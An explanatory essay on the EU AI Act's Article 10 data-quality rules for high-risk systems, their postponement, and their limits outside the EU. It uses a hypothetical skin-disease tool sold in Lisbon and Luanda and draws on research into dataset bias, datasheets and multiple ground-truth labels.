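Article 10 covers only "high-risk" systems. The law firm Cooley lists systems used for hiring, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, along with AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. A chatbot that ranks countries by intelligence generally falls outside the article unless someone uses it for one of these purposes. Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

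The table summarises the main duties in the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026. The examples show the kind of problem each clause addresses, although most of the systems involved are not high-risk.

| Clause | What developers must do | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(b), (c) | Manage where data come from and how people label and clean them | A filter that mistakes Shona for English |
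| 10(2)(d) | Set out what the data are supposed to measure | Possessions as a measure of poverty |
| 10(2)(f), (g) | Look for biases likely to harm health, safety or rights, and reduce them | Harmless variants reported to Black patients as disease-causing |
| 10(2)(h) | Identify data gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | A survey without refugee camps |
| 10(3) | Use relevant, "sufficiently representative" data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Phone records without most rural women |
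| 10(4) | Take the setting of use into account | A poverty model trained in other provinces |

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" data. Developers have to judge whether their data qualifies based on the system's purpose and the groups of people it is for. They may combine datasets, so a collection with few dark-skinned patients is acceptable if another makes up for it. The Act's preamble extends the standard to labels (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*).

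The standard applies to both training and test data, but Article 10 does not require the test data to come from an independent source. A company can train on half of one hospital's records and test on the other half, which will contain the same doctors' mistakes.

Checking whether a dataset represents an ethnic group may require information about people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. Article 10 used to allow developers to process such information in limited cases to detect bias. The 2026 amendment removed that permission from Article 10, which now refers to Article 4a. According to Cooley, developers may still process sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, but the rule now also covers systems that are not high-risk.

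### Why the rule does not apply yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

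Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to those standards, as *Standardised bias?* explains. One draft will define ways to measure how representative a dataset is, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. In June 2025, the head of the working group was still asking for help with measures of bias, as Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) shows. His outline of the dataset standard includes a section on the independence of test data, which could partly fill the gap in Article 10. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed this standard and the one on bias as under development.

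Some systems may escape the rules for much longer. Cooley notes that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

### From Lisbon to Luanda

Suppose a Portuguese company makes software that examines photographs of skin and flags serious disease. It finds 90% of cases on light skin and 60% on dark skin. In Lisbon, 10% of the patients with such diseases have dark skin, while in Luanda, the capital of Angola, 95% do. The share of cases it finds in each city is:

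Lisbon: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 60% = 87%

Luanda: 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 60% = 61.5%

When the high-risk rules take effect, Article 10 should help the dark-skinned patients in Lisbon, because they are among the people the tool is for. If the company collects more photographs of dark skin as a result, patients in Luanda will probably benefit too. But the new photographs won't show diseases that occur in Luanda and not in Lisbon, so the tool will still have no label for those diseases.

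Article 10 may not cover the tool by then. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices under the high-risk rules but to let the Commission limit those rules where device law protects patients equally well. A separate proposal would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements (Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*). TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, has criticised the European Parliament health committee's position on this reform and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament plans to vote on the reform in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026)).

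Even if the Act still covers the tool, selling it in Luanda creates no new duty under Article 10. The Act applies to systems that companies sell or supply for use in the EU, or whose output people use there. In the copy published by ETO AGORA, the Act's stated purpose is to protect people against harmful effects "in the Union".

The company also largely sets its own standard. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an annotated copy of the Act, defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the company states there that its system is "for clinics in Portugal", a lack of photographs from Luanda does not prevent compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to satisfy Article 10(4). The presumption does not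 cover Article 10(3), so the company would still have to show that its data represent Lisbon's patients.

An exception would be a hospital in Lisbon that used the tool to give second opinions on patients in Luanda, because people would be using its output in the EU and those patients would be among the people it was for. The company might also weaken its position by advertising the same product for both cities, which gives it a reason to keep its European documents narrow. Ordinarily, though, a Portuguese company could sell the tool in Luanda without any duty under Article 10 to represent Angolans, even though an Angolan company selling in Lisbon would need data that represent Lisbon's patients.

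Judging data by where a tool is used is sensible, since a tool for Lisbon does not need to recognise every disease in Luanda. If Angola adopted the same wording in its own law, the company would need data that suit Luanda. Lisa Udechukwu, a data quality analyst and executive member of Africa Privacy Roundup, called for equivalent rules in an interview with the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, arguing that the AI Act "was written largely for a European context". But enforcing Article 10 would be much harder than copying it, and the EU itself has not finished the standards for measuring compliance. A company might also decide that a small market was not worth the cost of new data, leaving Angolan clinics without the tool.

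### Why counting people is not enough

Even in Lisbon, an auditor who only counted photographs could miss serious problems. A dataset might include many dark-skinned patients whose doctors had failed to record their diseases. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested three problems separately and together:

| Problem | What the researchers varied | Example |
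|---|---|---|
| Underrepresentation | Share of a disadvantaged group's records missing from training | Keeping 200 of 1,000 gives 0.8 |
| Label bias | Share of the group's positive labels changed to negative | Relabelling 30 of 100 ill patients as healthy gives 0.3 |
| Proxies | How well other information predicts who belongs to the group | Guessing at random gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1 |

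A proxy is information that stands in for group membership, such as a postcode that reveals a person's likely ethnicity, and it remains in the data after the ethnicity column is deleted. The researchers measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess each person's group from the remaining information. Their measure is the chance that this model scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen person outside it.

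Suppose the model gives two members of the group scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other people scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a member with a non-member. The member scoring 0.9 comes out ahead in all three of their pairs, and the member scoring 0.4 does so in two:

proxy strength = (3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 0.83

Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets covering subjects such as credit, employment, reoffending, chest X-rays and skin conditions. They introduced different amounts of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies into the training data, then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than they had expected from earlier research, even though they sometimes removed the disadvantaged group entirely. Combinations of label bias and proxies could do far more harm.

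To apply one group's wrong labels only to that group, a model must be able to tell the groups apart from the data. Adding more patients with the same wrong labels could then make the model worse. An auditor who checked only whether the dataset was "sufficiently representative" might still approve it.

Missing data still matters for Luanda. A model trained only on men's chest X-rays can learn much of what it needs to diagnose women, but one trained only on data from Lisbon cannot learn to name a disease that never occurs there. The researchers call their test data "unbiased", meaning only that they added no bias of their own. They point out that police target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime records against Black Americans, so some of the test answers on crime may already have been skewed.

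The team proposes a "data bias profile" that reports a separate measure for each problem. The profile uses only the dataset itself, so it is easy to produce and helps show where to look for problems, but it cannot replace an outside check. To find out how many diseases the doctors in Lisbon missed, someone would have to re-examine patients or use laboratory results.

### Datasheets, and whose answer counts as correct

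Dataset makers can also disclose such limits voluntarily. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", standard documents that describe where a dataset came from, how it was made and what it is suitable for. A hospital in Luanda could refuse to buy the skin tool without a datasheet, even if no law required one.

Udechukwu thinks ordinary datasheets leave out the most important questions. Her proposed Culturally Contextual Datasheet also covers whose definition of "correct" the labellers used, whose dialect they treated as standard, and whose idea of relevance or safety shaped their instructions. The skin tool's makers would have to disclose that a "correct" diagnosis meant the opinion of dermatologists in Lisbon.

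The proposal partly overlaps with Article 10, which already requires developers to consider labelling and the assumptions behind their data. But Udechukwu's questions are more specific, so they are harder to answer with a general statement about quality. In the interview, she supports the proposal with her experience managing labelling at companies including Pinterest and Meta. She says the people who write labelling guidelines are almost always in rich, English-speaking countries, but she gives no count.

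Dataset makers often leave out basic information. More than half of the human-annotated tests that Kraft and colleagues reviewed had no description of their annotators. Högberg and colleagues write that there is still no standard vocabulary for describing limits that result from how a dataset was made.

Disclosure does not always change how people use a dataset. ImageNet is still a common standard for image classifiers, years after Shankar and colleagues reported its American skew. Högberg and colleagues report that the Adult dataset was collected to demonstrate a program for displaying data. Researchers have since used it for many other purposes, and it is one of the seven datasets in Ceccon's study. Documentation may still help, since other teams may have read about a dataset's limits and chosen a different one. An experiment could test this by giving some teams a dataset with a datasheet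 and others the same dataset without one, then comparing what they use it for.

### Testing against more than one ground truth

A single task can have several possible ground truths. Högberg and colleagues cite a study that catalogued "fresh" impact craters on Mars. A crater counted as fresh only if the spot had been photographed before and after the impact, so some recent craters were probably labeled "not fresh" just because nobody had an earlier picture.

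Högberg and colleagues say that machine learning has no standard way to compare the effects of such choices. One way to compare them is to build several sets of ground-truth labels for the same task and report a model's results on each. The study of South African men's genetic variants did something similar with two sets of labels, and the prediction tools did significantly worse for those men on only one of them.

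For the skin tool, dermatologists in Lisbon and Luanda could separately label the same 1,000 photographs. If the tool matched the Lisbon labels 90% of the time and the Luanda labels 75% of the time, that difference alone would not show which doctors were right. But if laboratory results for some of the photographs mostly supported the doctors in Luanda, the company would know that its tool had learned mistakes from Lisbon.

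Using several sets of labels costs more than using one. If three doctors in each city spent two minutes on every photograph, the work would take 200 hours, half of it from dermatologists in Luanda, who may have little time to spare. The company could save money by relabelling only the test photographs and leaving the much larger training set alone. Having several results also makes tools harder to compare, and a company could advertise the 90% and put the 75% in an appendix. To prevent this, a regulator or hospital would need to decide before the test which result would determine whether the tool passed.
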